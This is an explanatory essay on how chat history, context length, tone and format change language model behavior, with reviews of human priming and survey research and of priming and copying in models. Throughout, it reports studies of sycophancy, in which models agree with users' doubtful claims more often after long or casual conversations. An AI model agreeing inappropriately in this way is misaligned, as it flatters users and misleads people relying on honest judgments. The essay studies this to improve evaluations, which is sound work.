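# How context length, register and conversational format shift language model behavior, and which controls evaluations need

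## What a context contains besides information about the user

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes each new token from all the text before it, which is called the context. In a chatbot, the context includes the user's latest message, and usually also the earlier messages of the conversation, instructions from the company running the service, and sometimes a stored description of the user. All of it has to fit in the context window, the largest amount of text the model can process at once, which in some recent models is more than a million tokens.

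The earlier parts of a context change how a model responds to the later parts. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) gave five models the chat histories of 38 people, and four of the models sided with the user more often than they did with no history. The models may have picked up something about each person and adjusted to it, but a chat history also adds length, many messages, a tone, a set of topics and a chatbot's earlier answers. Shomik Jain, the lead author, suggested in MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content, since even synthetic conversations with no details about the user raised agreement in some models.

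If information about the user causes the extra agreement, a developer can address it by changing what the system remembers. If length or tone causes it, the effect occurs in every long or chatty conversation, even if the user never turned memory on, and evaluators will miss it if they ask their question without any prior conversation.

### How a test of behavior works

Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat model continues a single sequence of tokens. Software called a chat template produces that sequence by joining the messages and adding markers that show where each message, or turn, starts and whose it is. The guide lists three common roles: the user, the assistant (the model) and the system. The system's message, known as the system prompt, usually comes first and sets out how the model should act. A chat model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers.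 Evaluators do not always apply a template. *Chat Templates*, the guide to the benchmarking program lm-evaluation-harness, describes a switch for turning it on, so the same question can reach the same model in two different forms.

Many tests of behavior are zero-shot, which here means that nothing comes before the probe (the fixed question on which the tester scores the model). One answer tells little, so testers run hundreds or thousands of probes and report a rate. That rate measures what a model tends to do, or its propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes from capability, or what the model can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, warn that such rates depend on the mix of situations in the test and also reflect differences in ability. For example, a model that endorses a false claim about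 tax law may be deferring to the user, or it may not know the law.

The mix of situations in an evaluation can greatly affect a model's score. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) ran 3,298 probes on 14 models. With no context, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% on probes where the user signaled little openness to disagreement and 14.0% where the user signaled a lot. Measuring the effect of context therefore requires using identical probes in every context being compared.

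*Personas Are Not People* (2026) borrows from personality psychology and writes behavior as Y = τ + s(X) + ε, where τ is a stable level, s(X) is the response to a situation X, and ε is noise. A zero-shot test measures the sum at only one value of X, the empty context, so it can't show how much s(X) changes as the context fills.

Sycophancy is the disposition with the most evidence behind it. Deference means giving weight to what the user or another source says over the model's own judgment, and it is often right, since people know their own tastes and circumstances better than a model does. Sycophancy is excessive deference, and *OP-Bench* (2026) defines it in nearly those words. Researchers have to choose what counts as excessive. Jain and colleagues adapted stories whose tellers an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, and counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the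 teller was at fault in any way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues labeled the validity of each claim in their probes beforehand and counted only agreement that the claim did not warrant. Rates from the two studies therefore shouldn't be compared with each other, though changes within each study are still informative.

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so both teams used a judge model, a language model that scores the answers of the model under test. The judge of Bhattacharjee and colleagues matched the human majority on 275 of 299 answers, and that of Jain and colleagues agreed with people 81.5% of the time. Those error rates are larger than many of the effects being measured, but errors that fall equally on both conditions mostly shrink a difference rather than create one. Errors that depend on the condition are a worse problem. This could happen if a long context makes the answers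 longer or warmer and the judge scores warmth as agreement.

### The parts of a context

Suppose a woman spends an hour asking a chatbot about a quarrel with her brother, then asks whether it is wise to put all her savings into one stock. The chat contains information about the user: she is a nurse, is about thirty and hates being contradicted. It also has a topic and social content, a family quarrel full of hurt feelings, which would be there whoever had typed it. It contains a pattern of earlier answers, in which the assistant may have taken her side ten times in a row. Its register is casual, with no capital letters and a few jokes. Its conversational format is forty short alternating turns, though the same words could have been pasted in as one document, and it has a length. If the model now approves of the stock purchase more readily than it would have without the chat, any of these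 six features could be responsible.

These features of a context are hard to separate, even for an experimenter who controls every word. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared personal conversations with a filler of questions and answers on math, science and coding, and held both to about 32,000 tokens. The filler had 89 messages and the personal conversations averaged 226, because people write shorter turns when they chat than when they do mathematics. Matching the number of turns instead would have made the lengths unequal.

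### Splitting the effect of a history

A simple decomposition helps to keep track of what a given experiment has compared. Let R be the rate of a behavior under a given context. Then:

R(own history) − R(no context) = [R(neutral filler) − R(no context)] + [R(stranger's history) − R(neutral filler)] + [R(own history) − R(stranger's history)]

The middle terms cancel, so the equation holds whatever the rates turn out to be. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran all four conditions. They wrote each probe for one of 953 synthetic personas, and for the stranger they picked a persona as different as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity. The changes in inappropriate agreement, averaged over the 14 models, were these:

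| Comparison | Change (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler minus no context | −1.5 | −1.8 to −1.1 |
| Stranger's history minus neutral filler | +3.7 | +3.3 to +4.0 |
| Own history minus stranger's history | −0.5 | −0.9 to −0.1 |
| Own history minus no context | +1.7 | +1.3 to +2.1 |

So a user's own history did raise inappropriate agreement, but apparently not because it was the user's own.

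The filler comparison comes closest to measuring the effect of context length, but it also includes the effects of having earlier turns at all, the filler's dry register and subject, and the style of its answers. All 3,298 probes used the same filler text, and the interval in the table reflects only variation among probes. A different filler might have given a noticeably different number.

Replacing the filler with a stranger's history adds a person to the context. Nothing marks the history as someone else's, so it serves as false information about the user. The +3.7 therefore combines the effects of social talk, a chattier register and 2.5 times as many messages with the effect of having any user at all to draw inferences about.

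Comparing the user's own history with a stranger's comes closest to isolating the effect of accurate user information, because both histories have the same form. Their subject matter still differs, and a probe written for one persona is probably more closely related to that persona's past conversations than to anyone else's.

User information can affect the model's behavior even though the figure for own against stranger's history is small and negative. A one-paragraph profile of the right person, with no conversation between it and the probe, raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points, while a profile of the wrong person raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.3. The right profile added only 3.9 points when the filler stood between it and the probe, and 1.8 when the user's own conversation did. The brackets add up by arithmetic, but they are not three independent causes, because the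 effect of one part depends on what else is in the context.

### Whether any text is neutral

A serious objection is that neutral filler does not exist. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) recounts Jacob Andreas's 2022 argument that a model trained on human writing learns to model the people behind the text, and that a prompt conditions the model on a particular kind of person. *R²A* (2026) summarizes the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, which likewise holds that context helps determine which of many possible characters a model expresses. On either view, 89 messages of mathematics and code suggest a tutor, and tutors correct people. That might be why the filler lowered agreement, in which case the −1.5 has little to do with length.

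Long runs of whitespace are unusual input and can lower a model's performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) used whitespace to add length with as little distraction as possible. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested it on one small model with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% after 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% after the same amount of whitespace.

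A prompt's tone is also evidence about the situation. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with users on opinion topics 93% of the time when the prompt was framed as a casual chat with a friend, 5% of the time under a neutral framing and 2% under an expert one. A casual tone suggests a chat between friends, where people expect agreement.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, analyze the problem formally for simulated shoppers. They varied only the price of 40 grocery products and asked a model to fill in details the prompt had left out. As the stated price rose, so did the prices the model gave for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing product. The simulated demand curve rose and then fell, whereas a survey of about a thousand people produced the usual downward slope. Human subjects also fill gaps. *Disentangling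 Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) notes that changing the race on a CV may change what readers assume about social class. Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experimental design. This suits simulated shoppers better than tests of sycophancy, where a model that knows what is being tested may well behave differently.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe every prompt edit as a compound treatment, because it bundles the variable of interest with the particular words that carry it. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of the model's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1%. Among other remedies, they suggest varying the wording systematically and checking that the effect stays the same.

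That remedy yields a working definition in which an effect of context is content-independent to the degree that it persists when the content is replaced with other content unrelated to the user or the probe. An experimenter would run several fillers of equal length on unrelated subjects. The mean change estimates the content-independent effect, and the spread shows how much the choice of content contributes. Changes of −1.4, −1.5 and −1.6 points would be good evidence for an effect of length or format, while changes of −5, 0 and +0.5 would be poor evidence despite having the same mean.

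Bhattacharjee and colleagues used only one filler, so their result has not been tested with others. Liu had a model find a fact among 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Its accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 0.99 with all three, so at least for that model and task, whether length is harmless does not depend on the choice of filler.

The definition does not refute the objection, because all long fillers show at least that the user has been talking for a while, and a model may infer something from that. An effect that works through such an inference would still count as content-independent. This seems right, because anyone running a chatbot would encounter the effect in every long conversation, whatever the subject.

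Register is the hardest part to separate from information about the user, because style can reveal who is writing. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, placed real conversations before questions whose answers should not depend on who asks. Two models changed their answers with the person's ethnicity and gender, on more than half of the questions in some subject areas. The conversations differed in topic as well as style, so the result does not isolate register. A small case study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), is more directly relevant. Six models matched short texts to three real people, and most of the models were confident but wrong on the item where the young writer used formal language.

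Replacing a casual filler with a formal one may therefore also change the age or schooling that the model attributes to the user. An experimenter could state the user's age and schooling outright, so that the model has less to infer from style, but Gui and Toubia found that details stated in order to hold them constant become artificially salient in the model's decision. Unless a design separates style from the identity it suggests in some other way, a register effect is best read as the combined effect of both.

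## Priming and question-context effects in people

Psychologists were trying to separate the effects of wording, order and implied expectation long before anyone tested a chatbot. Much of this work concerns priming. *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming* (Sherman and Rivers, 2021) defines it broadly as the influence of an incidental stimulus, the prime, on later behavior without conscious guidance or intention. Some priming effects are among the most dependable results in psychology, while others have failed every independent replication attempt. The dependable effects tend to be those in which the prime is closely related to the response, as when reading a word speeds up the reading of a related word. The others tend to involve a weaker connection, as when a list of words is supposed to change how fast someone walks.

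### Words and sentence structures

Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, showed 12 high school students two strings of letters at a time and asked them to press "yes" if both were English words. Some pairs were common associates, such as bread and butter or nurse and doctor. The unrelated pairs were the same words reshuffled, such as bread and doctor, so the words themselves could not account for a difference in response time. The students took 855 milliseconds on average to accept an associated pair and 940 to accept an unrelated one. Eleven of the 12 were more than 30 milliseconds faster on associated pairs. In a second experiment, with 12 other students and a different rule for responding, students were 117 milliseconds faster on average. The usual explanation of this effect, known as semantic priming, is that reading a word partly activates related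 words in memory.

Sentence structure carries over as well. In experiments Kathryn Bock published in 1986, people who repeated a sentence aloud and then described an unrelated picture tended to reuse the sentence's structure. After repeating a passive sentence, people are more likely to say "the church was struck by lightning" instead of "lightning struck the church."

*A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production* (Mahowald, James and colleagues, 2016) pooled 73 papers on this effect, with more than 5,000 participants. It measures the effect as an odds ratio, the odds of a structure after its prime divided by the odds without it. If speakers use the passive 34% of the time after a passive sentence and 20% after an active one, the ratio is (0.34/0.66) / (0.20/0.80), or about 2.1. The average across the papers was 1.67 when the prime and the new sentence shared no important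 words, and 3.26 when they did. Speakers who would otherwise choose a structure half the time would therefore choose it 63% of the time in the first case and 77% in the second. The structural part of the effect fades rather slowly as other material comes between the prime and the new sentence, while the boost from shared words fades quickly.

Mahowald and colleagues found no sign of major selective reporting in experiments that tested only whether structural priming occurs, and estimated that these had an 82% chance of detecting it. For experiments on what strengthens or weakens priming, the figure was only 53%. *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming experiments in children* (Kumarage, Donnelly and Kidd, 2024) combined 37 studies with 2,378 children and found that they show priming too, with an average effect that would raise the use of a structure from 50% to 81%. According to the Open Encyclopedia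 of Cognitive Science, the results in children fit the idea that priming is a form of learning from prediction errors, in which each surprising sentence slightly adjusts what a speaker expects.

### Walking speed and trivia scores

Researchers on behavioral priming went further, claiming that a few words could change what people do in a task that has nothing to do with language. John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows published the best-known case in 1996. They had students put scrambled sentences in order, and half the students got sentences containing words associated with old age, such as wrinkle and bingo. As each student left, an assistant in the corridor used a stopwatch to time their walk over 9.75 meters. Students who had read the old-age words took about a second longer. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 15 students per condition, and got similar results. Of 19 students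 questioned about it, one showed awareness of the words' influence.

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, suspected that the experimenter might have treated the two groups differently. The assistant with the stopwatch didn't know which sentences a student had received, but the experimenter who handed them out could have known. In their first experiment, the experimenters didn't know which group each student was in, and hidden infrared sensors timed 120 students. Those who had read old-age words took 6.27 seconds and the others took 6.39, a difference well within chance and opposite to the predicted direction.

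For a second experiment, Doyen and colleagues recruited ten experimenters, who tested 50 new participants. They told half of the experimenters that the old-age words would slow people down and the other half that they would speed people up. The first person each experimenter tested was secretly an actor who behaved as that experimenter had been told to expect. This time the experimenters knew which participants had received the old-age words, and they used a stopwatch alongside the sensors.

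| What experimenters expected | Timing method | Old-age words (s) | Neutral words (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 | 6.52 |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 | 6.01 |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 |

The experimenters' expectations apparently affected both how people walked and how they were timed. When experimenters expected slow walking, the sensors recorded slower walking. When they expected fast walking, the stopwatch showed a gain of 0.63 seconds that the sensors did not, so the error was in the timing. Each group had only five experimenters, so the effect sizes are rough. Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words and the expectation both mattered. But people slowed down only when an experimenter knew who had received the words and expected those people to walk slowly, so it is hard to say whether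 the words had any effect by themselves.

In 1998 Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that people who imagined life as a professor did 13 percentage points better on a trivia quiz than people who imagined life as a soccer hooligan. *Registered Replication Report* (O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) describes a much larger test, which Dijksterhuis helped to design. Participants spent five minutes writing about themselves as a professor or a hooligan, then answered 30 trivia questions, supposedly for a different student's project. A computer assigned the roles, so the experimenters didn't know which role each participant had. Across 23 laboratories and 4,493 participants, the professor group scored 0.14 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.71 to 1.00. Only two laboratories had intervals that excluded zero, and the hooligan group scored higher in both.

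One result in that report favors the original claim. When asked afterwards, 62.7% of participants thought there could be a link between the writing and the quiz. Among the others, the professor group led by 2.07 points, with an interval from 0.57 to 3.57. This is weak evidence, because the researchers sorted people by an answer they gave after the experiment, and being in the professor group may itself have affected whether they suspected a link. When O'Donnell and colleagues included all 40 laboratories that had sent data, the lead among unsuspecting participants shrank to 1.24 points, with an interval that included zero.

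### Why the averages and the replications disagree

Defenders of behavioral priming have replied that a few failures should not outweigh a whole literature. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, averaged 352 effects from 133 studies and found a positive effect of d = 0.33 to 0.35, depending on the statistical model. The measure d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups, so priming shifted behavior by about a third of a standard deviation on average. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, extended the search to 351 studies and found d = 0.37. They report that the effect remained after several corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish mainly positive results.

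The reliability of these averages depends on the studies behind them. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a blogger's critique, points out that only three of the 224 reports in the second of these meta-analyses described preregistration, in which researchers fix their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the data. The critique puts the average effect in the preregistered studies at about d = 0.02. Three reports are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a similar pattern appears in a 2019 meta-analysis of 246 money-priming effects, summarized by Dai and colleagues. Published and unpublished reports showed a significant effect, while preregistered ones did not.

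Counting close replications avoids most of the problem, since a team that sets out to repeat a specific experiment usually reports what it finds. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) covers 70 close replications of 49 findings. The original studies had 63 participants on average and the replications 434. Eighteen of the replications had at least one of the original researchers on the team, and 12 of those found a significant effect in the original direction, with an average of d = 0.40. None of the 52 replications by independent teams did, and their average was d = 0.002, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.03. Even if none of the effects existed, about one of the 52 would be expected to reach significance in the original direction by chance.

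The 49 findings aren't a random sample of the field, because replicators probably pick famous and surprising results. Two defenders of priming, Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack, quoted by Weingarten and colleagues, argue that a replication has to recreate the psychological conditions of the original, not just its procedure. A word list that suggested frailty to American students in the 1990s may suggest something else in Brussels twenty years later. Others have said that priming requires an experienced experimenter. Mac Giolla and colleagues answer that more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, and that some hidden condition would have had to cancel the effect in all 52 attempts. They ask the original researchers to state in advance the circumstances in which a finding should hold. I see no good way around that demand, because without it no failed replication could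 count against the claim.

Sherman and Rivers offer a partial defense based on study design. In the reliable kinds of priming, each person sees every type of prime, usually over hundreds of trials, and so serves as their own comparison. In the disputed kinds, each person sees one prime and gives one response, so ordinary differences between people remain in the data. When Sherman and Rivers kept only each person's first trial from four well-established priming tasks, only one of the four effects was still significant, and barely. They calculate that a task like Meyer and Schvaneveldt's needs 17 participants when everyone sees both kinds of pair, and 602 when each person sees only one kind.

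Sorting priming effects by distance therefore partly sorts them by experimental design, and the early experiments could easily have missed a small far effect. The same argument implies that many of the early positive results were flukes, because an experiment with 15 people per group reaches significance only when the observed difference is very large. The argument does not support professor priming, because tests with thousands of participants ruled out a difference of more than one point. Sherman and Rivers accept that some of these effects are probably not real and cite nine experiments with 1,325 participants that found no influence of romantic motives on spending.

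### Questions that change the answers to other questions

Survey research is closer to a language model's situation than studies of walking speed are. A survey respondent reads some text, answers a question about it and moves on to the next question with the earlier questions and answers still in mind. A chatbot given a probe at the end of a conversation is in roughly the same position, and it also answers in words.

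Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) by giving opposite statements to random halves of a sample. About 60% of one half agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 57% of the other half agreed with the reverse. Since the halves differed only by chance, presumably at least 17% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they were given. Some of this may be due to politeness, haste, or the fact that each statement sounds reasonable until one thinks of its opposite. A researcher using only the first statement would have concluded that most Americans blame individuals.

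The order of questions can matter even more. In 1948 American interviewers asked whether the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them send home the news as they saw it. About 36% said yes when this question came first, and 73% said yes when it followed a question about whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found 55% and 75%. The usual explanation is that people who have just claimed a right for their own side feel bound to grant it to the other. The question about American reporters gave respondents no new information about Communist reporters, but it brought a norm of fairness to mind. The effect shrank from 37 percentage points in 1948 to 20 in 1980, which shows that the size of an order effect can depend heavily on when researchers measure it.

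Norbert Schwarz, Fritz Strack and Hans-Peter Mai (1991) found that the way an interviewer groups two questions can alter the answers. They asked people, in the same words each time, how satisfied they were with their marriage and with their life overall. The two answers had a correlation of 0.32 when the life question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question did. When a sentence introduced the questions as a pair, with marriage still first, the correlation fell to 0.18. Respondents apparently took the second question to be about the rest of their lives, since they had already covered their marriage. The groups were small, however, and when Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi pooled studies of this type in 2005, they found that question order usually had a small effect on reported life satisfaction.

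Long questionnaires also lower the quality of answers. Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak (2009) ran a web survey in which the same blocks of questions came early for some people and late for others. Late in the survey, people answered faster, wrote less in reply to open questions and rated the items in a list more uniformly. If the order had been fixed, these differences might have arisen because the later questions were duller. Tiredness and boredom are the obvious explanations.

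Participants may also respond to what they think the researcher wants. Martin Orne (1962) used the term demand characteristics for all the cues in an experiment that convey its hypothesis to participants. He tried to find a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. In one attempt, he gave them about 2,000 sheets of additions, and the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. When he then told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next, they continued for hours, and many assumed that the experiment was a test of endurance.

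To test what the cues could do by themselves, Orne proposed describing the procedure to people who had not gone through it and asking how they would behave. If their answers match the predicted result, researchers cannot tell from the experiment whether the treatment or the cues produced it. Guessing the hypothesis does not always produce the result, though. Nearly two thirds of the participants in the professor study suspected a link, but their scores still didn't change, perhaps because wanting to know the answer to a trivia question does not help much. People can agree on request much more easily, so cues are more likely to distort an experiment on sycophancy than one on knowledge.

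### Methods that carry over to language models

The stopwatch timings in Brussels are a good argument for blind scoring. If a judge model sees the whole conversation, or a label naming the condition, its scores may be biased toward the expected result, so evaluators should give it only the probe and the answer. The answer itself can still reveal the condition if, for example, it refers to an earlier joke. Doyen and colleagues noticed similarly that a glance at the test sheet was enough to reveal a participant's condition.

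Researchers need a neutral prime to tell which condition changed the results. The professor study compared professors with hooligans, so even a large difference would not have shown whether one role raised scores or the other lowered them. The 1971 study had a better control because it reshuffled the word pairs, so every word appeared in both conditions. Comparing a user's own history with a stranger's is the same kind of control.

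Reversed items distinguish agreement with a particular claim from a tendency to agree with any claim. If a model agrees with one user that a drug is safe and, in a fresh conversation, agrees with another that it is dangerous, its view of the drug can't explain both answers. Averaging the two versions cancels a constant tendency to agree, but evaluators of sycophancy want to measure that tendency, so comparing the versions is more useful to them.

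Direct replication should be easier with models than with students. A second team can use exactly the same text and, if the weights are available, exactly the same model, which removes most of the hidden conditions that defenders of priming have appealed to. But if outsiders can reach a model only through a company's service, the company may alter or withdraw it, making an exact repeat impossible. Researchers also still need to test other fillers, even when they can repeat the original study exactly.

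Findings about people cannot be assumed to hold for language models. People agree out of politeness and answer carelessly when they are tired. A model does not tire, but it might still give worse answers late in a long conversation, or agree with opposite statements. The cause would have to be different, such as patterns in its training text or the preferences of the people who rated its answers. Priming that fails in people may also work in models. Imagining life as a professor did not improve students' trivia scores because it could not give them facts they lacked, but a model that reads the word "professor" may continue with the kind of text that professors write. Priming experiments on models have to establish which of these effects occur, and in which models.

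## Priming in language models

In priming experiments with people, researchers time responses or count how often a certain kind of sentence occurs. They can measure priming more directly in a language model because it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which lets them calculate how much a prime changes the probability of a whole sentence.

### Repeated words and sentence structures

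Early work used material from psychology. *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (2020) tested BERT, an early language model, on word pairs that speed up human responses. Digutsch and Kosinski (2023), in *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, found that GPT-3 linked "lemon" more strongly with "lime" than with "sour" or "tourist". People show broadly the same pattern, although similarity of meaning mattered more in GPT-3 than it does in people.

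For sentence structure, Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, introduced a measure that later studies adopted:

Priming effect = log P(T_X | P_X) − log P(T_X | P_Y)

T_X is a target sentence with structure X, P_X is a prime with the same structure, and P_Y is a prime that describes the same event as P_X with a different structure. For the target "The professor sent the tea to the band", P_X is "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and P_Y is "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". Because the primes share their content, a difference between their effects is unlikely to come from the topic. A typical target had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸, or a natural logarithm of about −41. If the matching prime raises the logarithm to −40, the priming effect is 1 and the sentence has become 2.7 times as likely.

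In GPT2-large, a model from 2019, 60.5% of active targets and 81.0% of passive ones were more probable after a matching prime than after a mismatched one, where chance would be 50%. The effect grew with several matching primes in a row and shrank when other sentences came between prime and target. It also depended on meaning more than priming does in people. After nonsensical primes such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", the effect turned negative for two of the four structures.

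Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, split the measure of structural priming into the contributions of single tokens and found a flaw in it. Both versions of a target begin with the same words, such as "The girl gave the". If one prime makes those words more likely, the increase counts as priming for one structure and as the reverse for the other, even though the two versions are still identical at that point. In the models they tested, only 26% to 38% of items showed a positive effect in both directions. The best predictor of priming was word overlap between prime and target, including overlap in prepositions and articles, which has little effect on priming in people. Rarer primes had stronger effects, as they do in people.

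A change in probability does not guarantee a change in what a model writes. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, therefore had seven models complete sentences such as "The student sent the ...". None of the seven had been through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, so they were what researchers call base models. Averaging over the seven gives these rates:

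| Text before the unfinished sentence | "sent the book to the man" (%) | "sent the man the book" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| A sentence with neither structure | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| An unrelated sentence with the other structure | 19.9 | 4.3 |
| An unrelated sentence with the same structure | 27.3 | 9.0 |
| The same structure and a shared noun | 33.3 | 21.2 |

A sentence with neither structure had almost no effect. In the first column, a sentence with the *other* structure added about 11 points, and matching the structure added another 7. More than half of the increase therefore came from something that both primes share, probably the idea of one person giving something to another. Comparing only the matching prime with an empty context would have made the whole increase look like an effect of grammar.

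The odds of each structure were about 1.5 and 2.2 times as high after a matching prime as after the other, which is close to the 1.67 that Mahowald and colleagues found in people. The comparison is loose because most of the models' completions used neither structure, and human studies usually leave such responses out. The counts also come from an automatic classifier that agreed with human labels 86% to 90% of the time. In a smaller sample labeled by hand, the effects of the unrelated primes were in the same direction, but most were not statistically significant.

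Models also reuse grammar in conversation. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, analyzed 707 everyday dialogues in which 16 models had replaced one of the speakers. Every model shared more grammatical rules with the turn it was answering than with a random turn from another dialogue, though staying on topic could explain some of this overlap. Chat-trained models overlapped with the previous turn more than the original human replies did, but they no longer exceeded people once Eberstadt controlled for the number of structures in each reply. This control matters because a reply with more structures will match more of the previous turn by chance. The chat-trained models' odds of reusing a rule were 1.56 times those of their base versions before the correction and 0.60 times after.

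### Copying

One way for earlier text to affect later text is copying. Language models contain many attention heads, components that assign a weight to each earlier position in the text and bring information forward from the positions with high weights. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues described a type that they called induction heads, which continue a pattern that has occurred before. Suppose the name "Ada Quist" appears early in a text, and "Ada" appears again much later:

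1. A head in an early layer has attached to each token some information about the token before it, so the position of "Quist" carries the information that "Ada" came first.
2. When the text reaches the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer searches for positions that carry this information and finds "Quist".
3. The head raises the probability that "Quist" comes next.

The mechanism works without any information about who Ada Quist is. If it matches similar items as well as identical ones, it can also continue a format or a type of answer.

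Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, tested how much repetition depends on heads like these. They had 15 models classify 182 nouns as living or nonliving, four times each, with one to 15 other words between repetitions. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. By the fourth time, this difference had grown by 5.0 to 6.9 in base models. An increase of 5 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 150.

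Most of this gain seems to have come from copying the earlier answers. When Ren and Wang replaced those answers with dots and left the repeated nouns in place, the average gain in base models fell to 0.7. They also switched off the ten heads whose attention to the earlier occurrences best predicted the effect. In the base version of Llama 3, this cut the gain from 6.89 to 2.62, while switching off ten random heads left it at 6.12. This shows that attention to the earlier occurrences caused much of the gain, though not that the ten heads were induction heads.

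The chat version of Llama 3 gained only 2.05 to begin with, and removing its ten heads barely changed that. Two of the eight chat models did worse on repeated words. Ren and Wang suggest, among other possibilities, that chat training may teach models to avoid repetition. Results from base models may therefore overstate how much copying occurs in the chat-trained models that nearly all users talk to.

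Copying also implies that context length should matter mainly when the added text contains something to copy. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) supports this. Models had to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, and randomly chosen text before the pair generally had little effect on their accuracy. Text with the same structure as the test sentence raised accuracy if it was grammatical and lowered it if it wasn't, and both effects grew as the context got longer.

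### Inferring the situation

Copying can't easily explain why a filler of mathematics or recipes would change how often a model agrees with a user, since such a filler contains no agreement to copy. A second explanation is the one behind the doubt that any filler is neutral, namely that the filler suggests a certain kind of speaker or conversation. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) similarly describes a model as holding many perspectives at once, with the prompt inducing one of them. A simple formula expresses the idea:

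P(answer | context, probe) = Σ_z P(answer | z, probe) × P(z | context, probe)

Here z stands for a possible situation, such as a friendly chat or an expert review. The formula weights the probability of the answer in each situation by that situation's probability given the text so far, then adds up the results.

Suppose a conversation must be either a friendly chat, in which a model agrees with a doubtful claim 60% of the time, or an expert review, in which it agrees 20% of the time. If the two are equally likely given the probe alone, the model agrees 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% of the time. If an experimenter adds casual filler about weekend plans and the probability of a friendly chat rises to 80%, the rate becomes 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. Agreement rises by 12 points even though the filler is unrelated to the claim. By Bayes' rule, the filler only has to be four times as likely to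 occur in a friendly chat as in an expert review to produce this increase.

The change equals the gap between the situations (40 points) multiplied by the change in probability (0.3). So a filler should have little effect if the question gets the same answer in every situation, as simple arithmetic does, or if the probe makes the situation obvious. In this example, no filler could push agreement above 60% or below 20%, and the 1.5-point fall that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured after their technical filler would need a change in probability of less than 0.04.

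The formula assumes that context affects the answer only through z. Copying violates that assumption, because a model may repeat an earlier phrase whatever the situation. An experimenter could separate copying from inference by stating the situation explicitly in the probe. If the effect of context then disappears, it was probably due to the model inferring the situation. An effect that remains needs another explanation, such as copying or the general effects of length on a model's abilities.

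The main weakness of this account is that, after seeing almost any result, one can think of a situation that would explain it. If filler text made up of recipes raised agreement, one could say that recipes suggest a friendly kitchen, and if it lowered agreement, that they suggest a strict cookery teacher. The account is testable only if researchers separately measure which situation the context suggests, for example by asking readers to guess it before anyone sees the results. Even if the account fits the results well, this does not show that a model calculates anything like these probabilities internally.

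### Values and beliefs after other text

Some experiments have tested for effects on traits much less closely related to the prime. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) gave models a standard questionnaire about personal values after simulated conversations on different topics. It measured whether a model kept its values in the same order across topics, and whether models or characters kept their ranking relative to each other. Mixtral, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and Qwen models were more stable than LLaMa-2 and Phi models. When models were instructed to play particular characters, the ranking among the characters was unstable and became less stable as conversations grew longer.

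The differences between topics suggest that the content had an effect, since the questionnaire stayed the same. The decline with length is harder to interpret, because a longer conversation both puts more text between the instruction and the question and adds more talk on the topic.

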